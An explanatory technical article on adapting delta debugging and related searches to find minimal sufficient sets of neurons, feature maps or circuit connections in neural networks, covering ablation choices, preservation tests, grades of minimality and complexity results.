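# Delta debugging and related searches for minimal feature sets that preserve model behaviour

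## What is searched for, and how removal is tested

Delta debugging is a software-testing method for shrinking an input that makes a program fail. It removes one block of the input at a time, reruns the program, and discards the block if the program still fails. Machine-learning researchers have adapted it, along with several simpler searches, to trained neural networks. The aim is to find a small group of parts, of the model or of its input, that preserves one of the model's behaviours when everything else is removed. The behaviour might be the label the model gives an image. A network has thousands of such parts, and often only a few matter for any one behaviour.

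The convolutional layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, for example, end in 2,048 feature maps, small grids of numbers that each record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The network averages each grid to a single number, and one last layer turns these averages into a score for every class. Suppose the network labels a photograph "goldfinch", and we want to know which maps are enough to keep that label. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) answers questions like this by setting some of the maps to zero, rerunning the rest of the network after them, and checking whether the same class still scores highest.

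### Components and ablation

A component is any part of a model or its input that an experimenter can remove separately, such as a word in a prompt, a neuron, a feature map or an attention head. The experimenter chooses how finely to divide the model or input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided the language model GPT-2 Small into about 32,000 connections between its parts and kept 68 of them for the task of finishing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Some parts may be exempt from removal. Khadka and colleagues study vision transformers, which process an image as 196 patches. They search over the patches but always keep the extra token from which the model computes its answer.

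A network cannot run with a hole in it, so ablation means overwriting a component's activation (the number or numbers it outputs) with a substitute. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list three common substitutes:

- Zero ablation puts in zeros. Khadka and colleagues consider this natural for internal units, where zero means no activation, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, record the criticism that the value is somewhat arbitrary.
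- Mean ablation puts in the component's average over a dataset. This erases what is particular to the current input and leaves a typical level of activity.
- Resample ablation, or interchange ablation, copies in the activation that the component has on a different input. Conmy and colleagues prefer it, citing the argument that zeros and averages push a network too far from states it could actually reach.

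Resampling also limits which components a test can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". The swap reveals components that process which leader is named, but misses those that only represent that the answer is a country, because their activations are the same in both prompts. A claim that a set of components is sufficient therefore applies only to the ablation used, since another ablation can give a different set.

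### The preservation test

N is the set of all n components, S is the set of components kept, and f_S(x) is the model's output on input x with everything outside S ablated. A preservation test T takes a kept set S and returns pass or fail. If T(S) = pass, S is a sufficient set.

Two values of T should be checked before any search begins. The full set N passes because nothing has been removed; Adolfi and colleagues call the entire network a trivial sufficient circuit. The empty set should fail. But with all 2,048 maps of ResNet-50 set to zero, the last layer outputs only its biases, so the top label is always the class with the largest bias. If the intact network also assigns a photograph to that class, the empty set passes a test of the top label, and a search would report that no feature maps are necessary.

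Most work on real models uses one of three tests. In each, f(x) is the full model's output, and a logit is a class's raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities.

Khadka and colleagues require the class with the highest logit to stay the same after removal, that is, argmax_c f_S(x)_c = argmax_c f(x)_c.

Under the **logit tolerance** criterion, the logit of the class of interest, k, may change by at most δ in either direction, so |f_S(x)_k − f(x)_k| ≤ δ.

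One test requires the KL divergence between the full and ablated models' output distributions to be at most a threshold τ: Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / p_S(y)] ≤ τ. Here p(y) and p_S(y) are the probabilities that the full and ablated models assign to output y. The sum is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

A small example shows how much the result depends on the threshold. A classifier has two classes, cat and dog, and four feature maps whose contributions are added together. Map A adds 3 to the cat logit, B adds 2 to cat and 1 to dog, C adds 1 to cat, and D adds 3 to dog. The results below are for four of the sixteen possible kept sets, using zero ablation and natural logarithms.

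| Kept set | Cat logit | Dog logit | Top class | Change in cat logit | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6 | 4 | cat | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 0 | cat | 3 | 0.04 |
| A, B | 5 | 1 | cat | 1 | 0.13 |
| A, B, C | 6 | 1 | cat | 0 | 0.24 |

With a logit tolerance of 3, map A alone is sufficient. At a tolerance of 1, the smallest set that passes is A and B, and at 0.5 it is A, B and C. The KL test ranks the same sets in the opposite order. With τ = 0.2, the set A, B, C fails even though it reproduces the cat logit exactly, because without D the model gives cat a probability of 0.99, against 0.88 in the full model. Adding components to a kept set can therefore turn a pass into a fail.

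The effect is just as large in trained networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, pruned a network of 31 neurons that recognises handwritten digits, using zero ablation and a test on small batches of images. The kept sets averaged 19.7 neurons with a logit tolerance of 0.5, 12.6 with a tolerance of 2, and 9.4 with a tolerance of 3. Changing the kind of test changed the average even more. An average of 5.2 neurons was enough when the winning digit only had to keep half its lead over the runner-up, but 25.6 were needed when none of the ten logits could move by more than 4. A claim that five neurons are enough to recognise a digit therefore means little without a statement of what they had to preserve.

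The best test depends on the purpose. The top-class test ignores confidence, so a set can pass even if the right label is barely ahead. KL divergence compares whole distributions, so for a language model it includes every word in the vocabulary, even those irrelevant to the task. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) note this problem with KL in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* and report task accuracy alongside it.

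A published threshold may limit the change from each deletion rather than the total change. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm deletes a connection if doing so raises the KL divergence by less than τ compared with the step before. At τ = 0.01, it would accept a hundred deletions that each add 0.009, leaving a total divergence of 0.9. The remaining connections are a sufficient set only if they also pass a test on the total divergence.

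### One input or many

Khadka and colleagues test one image at a time, so each set they find explains one decision. Other researchers look for the components behind a general ability, which requires testing over a dataset. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and looked for the smallest part of each that could do a simple task, such as choosing whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. A part passed if its loss on the task reached a target of 0.15 with the rest of the model mean-ablated. This test measures success at the task, not agreement with the full model, so a part could in principle pass by outperforming the full model.

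A kept set can pass a test on average while failing on some prompts. If it matches the full model exactly on 95 prompts and has a KL divergence of 3 on the other five, its mean divergence is 0.15, which is below a threshold of 0.2. Testing each prompt separately avoids this and also shows where a group of components matters. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested groups of neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B this way in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. One group passed their tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7 per cent of those prompts ended in the article "an".

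Both kinds of test run the model on examples, so they can establish only what Adolfi and colleagues call local coverage, which applies to a finite set of known inputs. Global coverage applies to all possible inputs.

### A set to keep and a set to break

A second search, easily confused with the one described so far, starts from the intact model and looks for a small set of components whose removal destroys the behaviour. A set B is a breaking set if T(N ∖ B) = fail, where N ∖ B means all components except those in B. For models that handle both images and text, *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) defines the goal as finding the smallest set of neurons whose ablation lowers average performance over a dataset by at least a threshold τ.

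The two searches can give different answers on the same model. In the cat-and-dog example, map C is a sufficient set under the top-class test because C alone puts cat ahead 1 to 0. But removing C from the full model doesn't change the top class, since cat still leads 5 to 4.

Chen and colleagues trace such differences to the way components combine. If two components feed a third through an OR, keeping either one preserves the behaviour, and breaking it requires removing both. If they feed it through an AND, preserving the behaviour requires keeping both, and removing either one breaks it. Chen and colleagues combine the two cases in a toy network whose output is (A1 AND A2) + (A3 OR A4). The smallest set that reproduces the full output consists of A1, A2 and one of A3 and A4. The smallest set whose removal eliminates both terms is the same size but has different members, namely A3, A4 and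 one of A1 and A2.

Real language models contain both patterns. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads, which normally do little but take over when the usual head is ablated. This is an OR, and it makes an important component look dispensable. The other pattern appears in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), which reports from tests on 21 models that masking as few as three neurons can make a model with billions of parameters collapse. Those three neurons form a breaking set, but this gives no reason to think they could produce a sentence with everything else ablated.

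A group that passes both a removal test and a keeping test supports a stronger claim, and Shilov and colleagues require both. Removing the group must raise the KL divergence to at least 0.7, and keeping it while ablating the other neurons in the same layers must hold the divergence to 0.2 or less. Their clearest case is a set of six neurons, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". On prompts ending in that article, removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them, plus four neurons that are active on a large share of all prompts, and setting the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers to zero gave 0.053. For the empty-set check described above, the researchers ablated all the neurons in the six layers except those four, which gave a median of 3.15. If the divergence had stayed near zero, the layers would have been irrelevant to the prediction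 and any six neurons would have looked sufficient.

The figure of 86,016 tends to obscure a limit of the result. The attention heads and all the other layers kept working throughout, so the six neurons are sufficient only within their own layers and could not run the model alone. They are also redundant with one another. Removing any one does almost no damage, so someone who tested them one at a time in the full model might conclude that none of them mattered.

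### Why cost is counted in tests

Testing every set to find the smallest sufficient one is practical only when there are few components. Each component is either kept or removed, so n components give 2ⁿ possible kept sets. The six "an" neurons give only 64, so all of them can be tested. The 31 neurons of the digit network give 2.1 billion, which would take about 25 days at a thousand tests a second. Hadad and colleagues also studied an image classifier with 72 convolutional filters; at a million tests a second, its 4.7 × 10²¹ sets would take some 150 million years. For the 2,048 maps of ResNet-50, the number of sets has 617 digits. Practical searches therefore test a tiny fraction of the sets and return one that is minimal in a weaker sense than being the smallest.

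Searches therefore differ in how many tests they make before they stop. Choosing the next set to try takes almost no compute compared with running the model. A test usually takes one or more forward passes (runs of the network from input to output). Khadka and colleagues store the feature maps once per image and rerun only the layers after them, so each test takes less compute than a full pass. A test over 500 prompts takes 500 passes. Resample ablation also needs a run on each substitute input, which Conmy and colleagues do once at the start, storing the results. At 500 prompts per test, a search that tries each of 2,048 components once makes about a million forward passes.

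## Four meanings of minimal and how hard each is to reach

Researchers use "minimal" for at least four properties of a sufficient set. The weakest can hold even for an entire network, and the strongest holds only for sets of the smallest possible size. Adolfi and colleagues defined the weakest for neural circuits because they wanted a property that a search could reach quickly. Hadad and colleagues later listed four grades in order of strength. In the table, S is a sufficient set and c is a single component.

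| Grade | What must also be true of S | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components makes the test fail | T(S ∖ {c}) = fail for some c in S |
| 1-minimal | Removing any single component makes the test fail | T(S ∖ {c}) = fail for every c in S |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller set inside S passes | T(R) = fail for every R ⊊ S |
| Smallest | No set with fewer components passes, inside S or elsewhere | T(R) = fail for every R ⊆ N with fewer components than S |

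Papers use different terms for these definitions. Hadad and colleagues call 1-minimal sets locally minimal and smallest sets cardinally minimal. Adolfi and colleagues use "minimal" for subset-minimal and "minimum" for smallest. As long as the empty set fails, a set that meets one definition also meets the weaker ones, so a smallest set is also subset-minimal, 1-minimal and quasi-minimal.

### A network of six nodes

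Hadad and colleagues separate the grades with a toy network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. The output is the XOR of six nodes, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The nodes compute the following:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = 0

Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the full network outputs x2. A kept set passes if, with every removed node replaced by zero, its output equals x2 for all four combinations of inputs.

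The set {v1} passes, and it is the smallest passing set because the empty set always outputs 0. The set {v2, v4} also passes, since x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) = x2. It is subset-minimal because neither node passes alone, although it is twice the size of {v1}. The set {v1, v2, v3} passes because v2 and v3 cancel, leaving x2. It is 1-minimal, since removing v1 gives an output of 0 and removing either v2 or v3 gives x1 XOR x2. But it is not subset-minimal, because removing v2 and v3 together leaves {v1}, which passes.

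The full set of six nodes is only quasi-minimal, because removing v1 breaks the set but removing v6 changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues instead illustrate quasi-minimality with v1 to v5, and mistakenly state that this set meets no stricter definition. Removing v1 makes the output 0, removing either v2 or v3 makes it x1 XOR x2, and removing either v4 or v5 makes it x1. None of these equals x2 on every input, so the set v1 to v5 is already 1-minimal.

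The network is small enough to check all 64 possible sets of kept nodes. Sixteen are sufficient, and all of them are quasi-minimal. The eight of these without v6 are also 1-minimal. Five of those eight are subset-minimal, namely {v1} and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. The smallest is {v1}. A search that guarantees a 1-minimal set could therefore return one, two, three or five nodes from the same network under the same test.

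The grades also take different amounts of work to confirm. Suppose someone reports a sufficient set of 20 components. One failed test, with the right component removed, shows that the set is quasi-minimal, and 20 failed tests, each with a different component removed, show that it is 1-minimal. Confirming that it is subset-minimal could require testing all 1,048,575 proper subsets. Confirming that it is smallest would require ruling out every set of 19 or fewer components in the whole model.

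Quasi-minimality puts no limit on size. If removing one particular feature map from ResNet-50 changes the label of a photograph, all 2,048 maps form a quasi-minimal set. A quasi-minimal set does contain a component whose removal breaks the set, which Adolfi and colleagues call a breaking point. They consider this useful for controlling a circuit, but removal is guaranteed to have this effect only while everything outside the set stays ablated. In the full network, a backup component may compensate for the removal.

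Adolfi and colleagues also argue that ACDC, which deletes connections one at a time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problems. This would help explain why circuits found by such methods often contain parts that a further search could remove.

### Monotone tests

A preservation test is monotone if adding components to a kept set never turns a pass into a fail. In symbols, if A ⊆ B and T(A) = pass, then T(B) = pass. The XOR test is not monotone, because {v1} passes and {v1, v2} fails. The KL test is not monotone either, as the cat-and-dog example showed.

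Under a monotone test, every 1-minimal set is also subset-minimal. To prove this, let S be 1-minimal and let R be any proper subset of S. S has at least one component c that R lacks, so R ⊆ S ∖ {c}. Because S is 1-minimal, S ∖ {c} fails. Under a monotone test, every subset of a failing set also fails, so R fails.

If the test is monotone, 20 failed removals, one for each component, rule out all 1,048,575 proper subsets of a 20-component set. Hadad and colleagues use the same argument to show that a single pass of greedy pruning with a monotone test ends in a subset-minimal set.

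Monotonicity also makes a breaking point more informative. If removing c makes S fail, no subset of S without c can pass, so c belongs to every sufficient set inside S. Without monotonicity, this inference can fail. In the XOR network, removing v2 from the full network changes the output, yet {v1} alone is sufficient.

Even under a monotone test, a subset-minimal set may not be the smallest. Suppose a model adds up the contributions of three components, and the test passes when the total is at least 2. A contributes 2, while B and C contribute 1 each. The test is monotone because no contribution is negative. {B, C} is subset-minimal because neither B nor C passes alone, but {A} is smaller. If a search tries removing A first, the test still passes, so the search discards A and can then remove neither B nor C. The gap can be arbitrarily large. If 100 components contributing 0.02 each replaced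 B and C, the same search would keep all 100, although A alone would pass.

Many tests on real networks are not monotone, because some components counteract others. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three hidden units and the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The first two terms cancel, so the output is x. Suppose the test requires an exact match for every x between 0 and 1. The network fails if any one unit is removed, so the full set of three is 1-minimal, but it passes if the first two are removed together, because the output is still x.

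The same construction works with any number of cancelling pairs. With 1,000 pairs, all 2,001 units form a 1-minimal set, although one unit is enough. A looser test could avoid this problem if each unit contributed less than the tolerance, because a search could then remove the units one at a time. Making the test monotone also avoids it, as Hadad and colleagues do with certified tests.

### How hard it is to find a small circuit

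The 2ⁿ possible kept sets do not by themselves make the smallest sufficient set hard to find. Finding the cheapest set of roads that connects every town also involves exponentially many options, yet a simple algorithm finds the best one quickly. To argue that a problem has no fast algorithm, complexity theorists usually show that such an algorithm would also quickly solve other problems that nobody expects to be solvable quickly.

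Adolfi and colleagues did this for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. The components are neurons, and a circuit is sufficient if it produces the same output on its own as the full network does. The table gives their results for a single known input and for all possible inputs.

| What the search must find | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
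| A sufficient circuit of at most k neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A subset-minimal circuit of at most k neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| A subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| A quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Open |
| A breaking set of at most k neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, such as its square or cube. Theorists treat this as the rough boundary of what is practical for large networks.

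A problem is in NP if checking a proposed answer takes polynomial time. Checking a proposed sufficient circuit of at most k neurons means counting its neurons, running it on the one input and comparing its output with the model's. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, but may lie outside NP.

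The class Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma-two-p") covers questions with two layers, such as whether there is a circuit that matches the full network on every input. Even checking a proposed circuit is hard, because there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images of 784 black-or-white pixels and the circuit must be right on all of them. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and theorists believe they are harder than NP-complete ones. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on a test dataset but fails on other inputs.

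The hardness proof for one input starts from the clique problem, which is NP-complete. Given a list of people and which pairs know each other, the problem is to decide whether there is a group of k people who all know each other. The proof turns the list into a network with an input neuron, an output neuron, one neuron for each person and one for each pair who know each other. A pair's neuron becomes active only if the circuit includes both people's neurons. The output neuron becomes active only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are active, which is the number of pairs in a group of k.

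Suppose k = 4 and we want a sufficient circuit of at most 12 neurons. The input and output neurons take up two of these, leaving ten. The output requires six active pairs, and six pairs involve at least four people. The ten neurons must therefore be exactly six pairs and four people, and those four all know each other. The same reasoning works for any k, so a fast method for finding small sufficient circuits would also solve the acquaintance problem quickly.

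This network has four layers however many people are on the list, so keeping a model shallow does not make the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues also examined other restrictions using parameterized complexity, which allows the running time to grow very fast in a few chosen quantities as long as it grows only polynomially in the size of the whole problem. The search stays intractable even when those quantities include the network's depth, its largest weight and the size of the circuit itself. (The search is W[1]-hard, and the conclusion that it is intractable rests on a conjecture similar to P ≠ NP.) A small circuit can therefore still be hard to find. Testing every group of six among the 86,016 neurons in the "an" experiment would take about 6 × 10²⁶ tests.

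Accepting a nearly smallest circuit does not make the search tractable either, at least under the five kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues studied. Under standard conjectures, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and no family of such algorithms can meet every percentage margin a user might choose. The other three kinds allow an algorithm to be wrong on a small number of networks, wrong with low probability, or occasionally slow, and these are ruled out too. The result about percentage margins does not by itself rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

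Counting the sufficient circuits would show how likely a search is to find one by chance, but this is also hard. For one input and a limit on circuit size, the counting problem is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are individually easy to check.

A quasi-minimal set is easy to find. Put the neurons in any order and remove them one at a time. The full network passes and the empty one fails, so at some point a pass turns into a fail. The last set before that point is quasi-minimal, and binary search can locate such a point in about log₂ n tests. Adolfi and colleagues leave open the version for all inputs. The same search would still need few tests, but each test would have to cover every possible input.

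The other open question, which is more important in practice, is whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a subset-minimal circuit of unlimited size, even for one input. Hadad and colleagues show that repeated greedy passes reach a 1-minimal set, the next weaker grade, in on the order of n² tests at most, and each test on one input is a single run of the circuit. So if the test is not monotone, a 1-minimal set is the strongest result a search can currently guarantee in polynomial time.

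### Smallest sets of input features

Finding a small breaking set is no easier when the components are input features. El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022), in *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks*, studied the smallest set of features that changes a model's prediction when altered. *CIDR* (2023), which builds on their work, calls this the minimal feature removal problem.

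Earlier researchers had shown that deciding whether k features are enough is NP-complete for ReLU networks. El Harzli and colleagues proved that it remains NP-complete for monotonic networks, in which raising a feature can never lower the output. (This property of the model is separate from whether the preservation test is monotone.) Their proof uses the problem of covering a list of requirements with as few choices as possible, such as hiring the fewest interpreters who together speak every language on a list. Each input feature represents an interpreter and changes from 0 to 1 if that person is hired. A hidden unit for each language switches on when at least one hired interpreter speaks it, and the prediction changes when all the units are on. Changing a feature from 0 to 1 is the only useful alteration, so the problem is just as hard when removing a feature means overwriting it with a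 preset value.

El Harzli and colleagues also state that a greedy algorithm finds the smallest set in polynomial time if the network has non-negative weights and continuous activation functions. Their proof relies on the ranking of features by effect staying the same when other features change, which is not true in general.

In one example, a network has six hidden units, and each unit's output rises in step with its input from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. The prediction changes when the six outputs add up to 6. Feature A switches on units 1 to 3, B switches on units 4 to 6, and C switches on units 2 to 5. On its own, C raises the total by 4, while A and B each raise it by 3. Once A is on, B adds 3 but C adds only 2. An algorithm that picks C first will need all three features, even though A and B are enough. The interpreter problem can also be encoded this way, so finding the smallest set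 is still NP-hard for such networks.

For sufficient sets of input features, the difficulty depends on what replaces the features outside the set. If the prediction must hold whatever values those features take, deciding whether k features are enough is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks, according to a proof cited by El Harzli and colleagues. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that the problem is NP-complete when a single fixed baseline replaces them, as in zero and mean ablation.

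In a monotonic network with on-off inputs, the first version also drops to NP-complete, because a prediction that holds under the least favourable replacement of the removed features holds under all the others. If the prediction is 1, for example, we only need to check the case where every removed feature is set to 0. Adding features back can then only raise the output, so the test is monotone, but the smallest set is still hard to find.

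### Worst cases and trained networks

If P ≠ NP, an NP-completeness result rules out an algorithm that is fast on every network, but there could still be one that is fast on the networks people train. The acquaintance network encodes a puzzle, and nobody would get it by training a model on images or text.

Some structures make the smallest set easy to find. When a model adds up separate contributions and the test is a single threshold on the total, as in the example with contributions of 2, 1 and 1, one can sort the components by contribution and keep the largest until their total is high enough. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers a related structure, in which each input feature passes through its own small network and the results are added. For these models, an algorithm can find a smallest sufficient set of features with a number of NP solver queries that grows only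 in proportion to the size of the model, though each query may be slow.

Another way to handle the worst case is to use solvers built for other NP-complete problems. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a program can efficiently translate the one-input circuit problem into SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. SAT is also NP-complete, but its solvers work reasonably well in practice. The problem for all inputs has no such efficient translation unless Σ₂ᵖ is no harder than NP.

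Redundancy might also help when many circuits can produce the same behaviour, because a search is then more likely to find one. But those circuits are rival explanations, and finding one gives no reason to prefer it to the rest. One question about redundancy that does have a workable algorithm is whether ablating up to k neurons from a chosen group can change the output. The running time grows exponentially only with the size of the group, so a group of 20 neurons needs at most about a million tests on one input.

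It is uncertain how much trained networks benefit from such structure. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against a benefit, since existing search methods often disagree with one another and return circuits that do not match the model. But Hadad and colleagues found that greedy pruning on the digit network sometimes produced a set whose size matched a proven lower bound. Neither finding is strong evidence about large models, because a better method might succeed where current ones do poorly, and the digit network is tiny.

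## How delta debugging finds a minimal set

In its standard form, delta debugging ends in a 1-minimal set, from which no single component can be removed without losing the behaviour. It removes components in blocks, so in good cases it discards most of a model in a few tests. In *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, Zeller (1999) developed the method to compare an older version of a program that works with a newer one that fails. Within a few hours, it searched 178,000 changed lines of the debugger GDB and found the one change that caused a failure.

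Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, applied the idea to inputs and called the algorithm ddmin. In one case, a web browser crashed when it printed a certain page. ddmin cut the 95 recorded user actions to three in 82 tests, and the page's 896 lines of HTML to one line in 57 tests.

### From programs to models

To apply delta debugging to a model, we ablate components instead of deleting lines or characters of the input. We then run the model instead of the program, and check whether it still shows the behaviour we want to preserve, as a debugger would check whether the crash recurs. Debugging papers say that a test fails when the crash recurs, but here we say that a test passes when the behaviour is preserved.

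A test on a program can have a third outcome. If the search deletes one bracket of a pair, the file may not compile, so the test cannot show whether the rest would have caused the crash. Zeller and Hildebrandt call this outcome unresolved, and ddmin treats it as though the crash had not occurred. An ablated network always produces some output, so a preservation test needs only two outcomes and the algorithm does not change.

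With a loose test, the search can return a set that passes for a different reason than the original did. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier version of the 2002 paper, reports two searches on a random input of 10,000 characters that crashed the text formatter troff. When any crash counted, three characters were enough. When the crash had to happen at the same place in the program, the search kept 393. The three characters had probably triggered a different bug. A test that checks only an image classifier's top class has the same weakness, because a few feature maps may produce the right label for reasons that play little part in the full model's decision.

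### The steps of ddmin

In the steps below, S is the current set of components and b is the number of blocks. (The debugging papers write n for the number of blocks, but here n is the number of components in the whole model.) The search starts with S = N and b = 2.

1. Divide S into b blocks of nearly equal size.
2. Test each block alone. If one passes, it becomes the new S. Set b to 2 and go back to step 1.
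3. If no block passes, test each complement, meaning S without one of the blocks. If one passes, it becomes the new S. Lower b by one, but not below 2, and go back to step 1.
4. If no complement passes and some block has more than one component, double b, up to the number of components in S, and go back to step 1.
5. If every block is a single component and nothing has passed, return S.

The search also stops if S shrinks to one component, since the empty set fails.

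In step 2, a small block is unlikely to pass alone, but if it does, the search discards everything else at once. In step 3, a complement is more likely to pass because it is closer to the full set, but the search then discards only one block.

Lowering b by one in step 3 keeps the blocks the same size. Suppose S has 32 blocks and the search removes the thirtieth. With b = 31, the remaining blocks are unchanged, and the search can go on removing blocks of that size. If b went back to 2, the search would have to go through 2, 4, 8 and 16 blocks before it returned to blocks about as small, which would take 30 tests of complements alone.

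Khadka and colleagues nevertheless reset b to 2 after each success in their version for vision models, and they leave out step 2, so their search tests only complements. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an intermediate version that tests each block on its own, but after a complement passes, it keeps the block size and continues with complements. Resetting b takes more tests, but it gives the search another chance to remove large blocks, whose boundaries now fall in different places.

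### A trace on eight components

Khadka and colleagues illustrate their version with eight components, of which only numbers 2 and 4 are needed. A kept set passes if it contains both. The following trace includes every test.

| Test | Current set | Blocks (b) | Removed | Kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | fail |
| 2 | 1–8 | 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | pass |
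| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | fail |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | fail |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | pass |
| 6 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2, 3 | 4 | fail |
| 7 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 4 | 2, 3 | fail |
| 8 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 | 3, 4 | fail |
| 9 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 | 2, 4 | pass |
| 10 | 2, 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | fail |
| 11 | 2, 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | fail |

Test 2 removes half of the components at once. Tests 10 and 11 confirm that neither of the two remaining components can be removed. With so few components, removing them in blocks saves no tests, since trying to remove each component once would have taken eight.

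Test 8 keeps the same set as test 3, and test 10 keeps the same set as test 6, so a program that stores its results runs the model only nine times instead of 11. The full version of ddmin, which includes step 2, also makes nine different tests on this example, though some of its sets differ from these.

Storing results matters more in the full version, because it returns to the same blocks repeatedly. Hodován and Kiss note this heavy reuse of earlier results in *Practical Improvements to the Minimizing Delta Debugging Algorithm*. Zeller and Hildebrandt's example has eight components, of which 1, 7 and 8 are needed, and takes 27 steps. They count 19 different tests, but two of those repeat earlier sets without being marked as repeats, so only 17 are different.

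### Why the result is 1-minimal

Suppose ddmin returns S. The search only replaced the current set with one that passed, so S is sufficient. If S has one component, it is 1-minimal because the empty set fails. Otherwise, the search stopped because every block was a single component and every complement had failed. Those complements are the sets S ∖ {c} for each component c in S, so T(S ∖ {c}) = fail for every c, which is the definition of 1-minimal.

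The search also always stops, because each success makes S smaller and each round without a success doubles b until every block is a single component.

This argument doesn't require the test to be monotone. It doesn't use step 2 either, so it also covers the version that tests only complements. The current set is sufficient throughout the search, so a user can stop early and still have a sufficient set, though it may not be 1-minimal. *R/ddmin.R*, the source code of a delta debugging function for the programming language R, lets users cap the number of tests for this reason.

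Subset-minimality, by contrast, is guaranteed only if the test is monotone. In the XOR network described earlier, v1 alone is sufficient, but the complement-only search can fail to find {v1}. The search removes v4, v5 and v6 together, which leaves v1, v2 and v3. It then splits these into {v1, v2} and {v3} and finds that it can remove neither block. It cannot remove any single node either, so it returns all three. If it had split them into {v1} and {v2, v3} instead, it would have removed v2 and v3 together and found {v1}.

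The full version finds {v1} because it tests v1 alone, but it can also miss a smaller set that passes. Suppose four components contribute 1, 5, 1 and −5, in that order, and the test requires a total of exactly 2. The two components that contribute 1 are enough, since the other two cancel. But ddmin tests only the two halves, which total 6 and −4, and then each single component and each group of three, none of which totals 2. So it returns all four components.

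Such gaps are common in software. Vince and Kiss, in *Evaluation of the fixed‐point iteration of minimizing delta debugging*, ran ddmin repeatedly on its own output until nothing changed. With lines as the components, this shrank the results by a further 48.08 per cent on average, but required extra tests. If the tests had been monotone, the first result would have been subset-minimal and further runs could have removed nothing. Resetting b to 2 gives some of the same benefit within a single run. After its last success, the search tries every block size on the final set, so running it again would only repeat failed tests.

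In *AutoDiDact*, Kumbhakern and Gopinath (2026) give the extreme case of a 95.4 KiB C program that crashes a compiler. Delta debugging on single bytes ran 232,803 tests and stopped at 45,061 bytes, not counting whitespace, when no single byte could be removed without losing the crash. Their own method first works out which bytes belong together, such as the letters of a name or a pair of brackets, and then removes them as whole units. It reached 151 bytes in 3,023 tests. Two brackets that can only be removed together are like the pairs of cancelling units described earlier.

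### How many tests ddmin needs

Zeller and Hildebrandt prove that ddmin takes n² + 3n tests in the worst case, which has two stages. In the first, no test passes until every block is a single component. Each round tests b blocks and their b complements, and b doubles from round to round, so this stage takes about 4n tests. In the second, only the last complement passes in each round, so the search removes one component per round. This takes 2(n − 1) + 2(n − 2) + … + 2 = n² − n tests.

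This count includes repeated tests of the same single components in the second stage, so storing results removes about half of the n² term.

No monotone test can produce this worst case. Suppose the current set is components 1 to 10. In the worst case, the search cannot remove component 9 until it has removed component 10. The set containing components 1 to 8 and 10 therefore fails although its subset, components 1 to 8, passes, which cannot happen with a monotone test. Even with a monotone test, the search can still need many tests if it goes back to the first block after every success. If every second component is needed, the search cannot remove any block larger than one component, and the single removals alone take about n²/8 tests.

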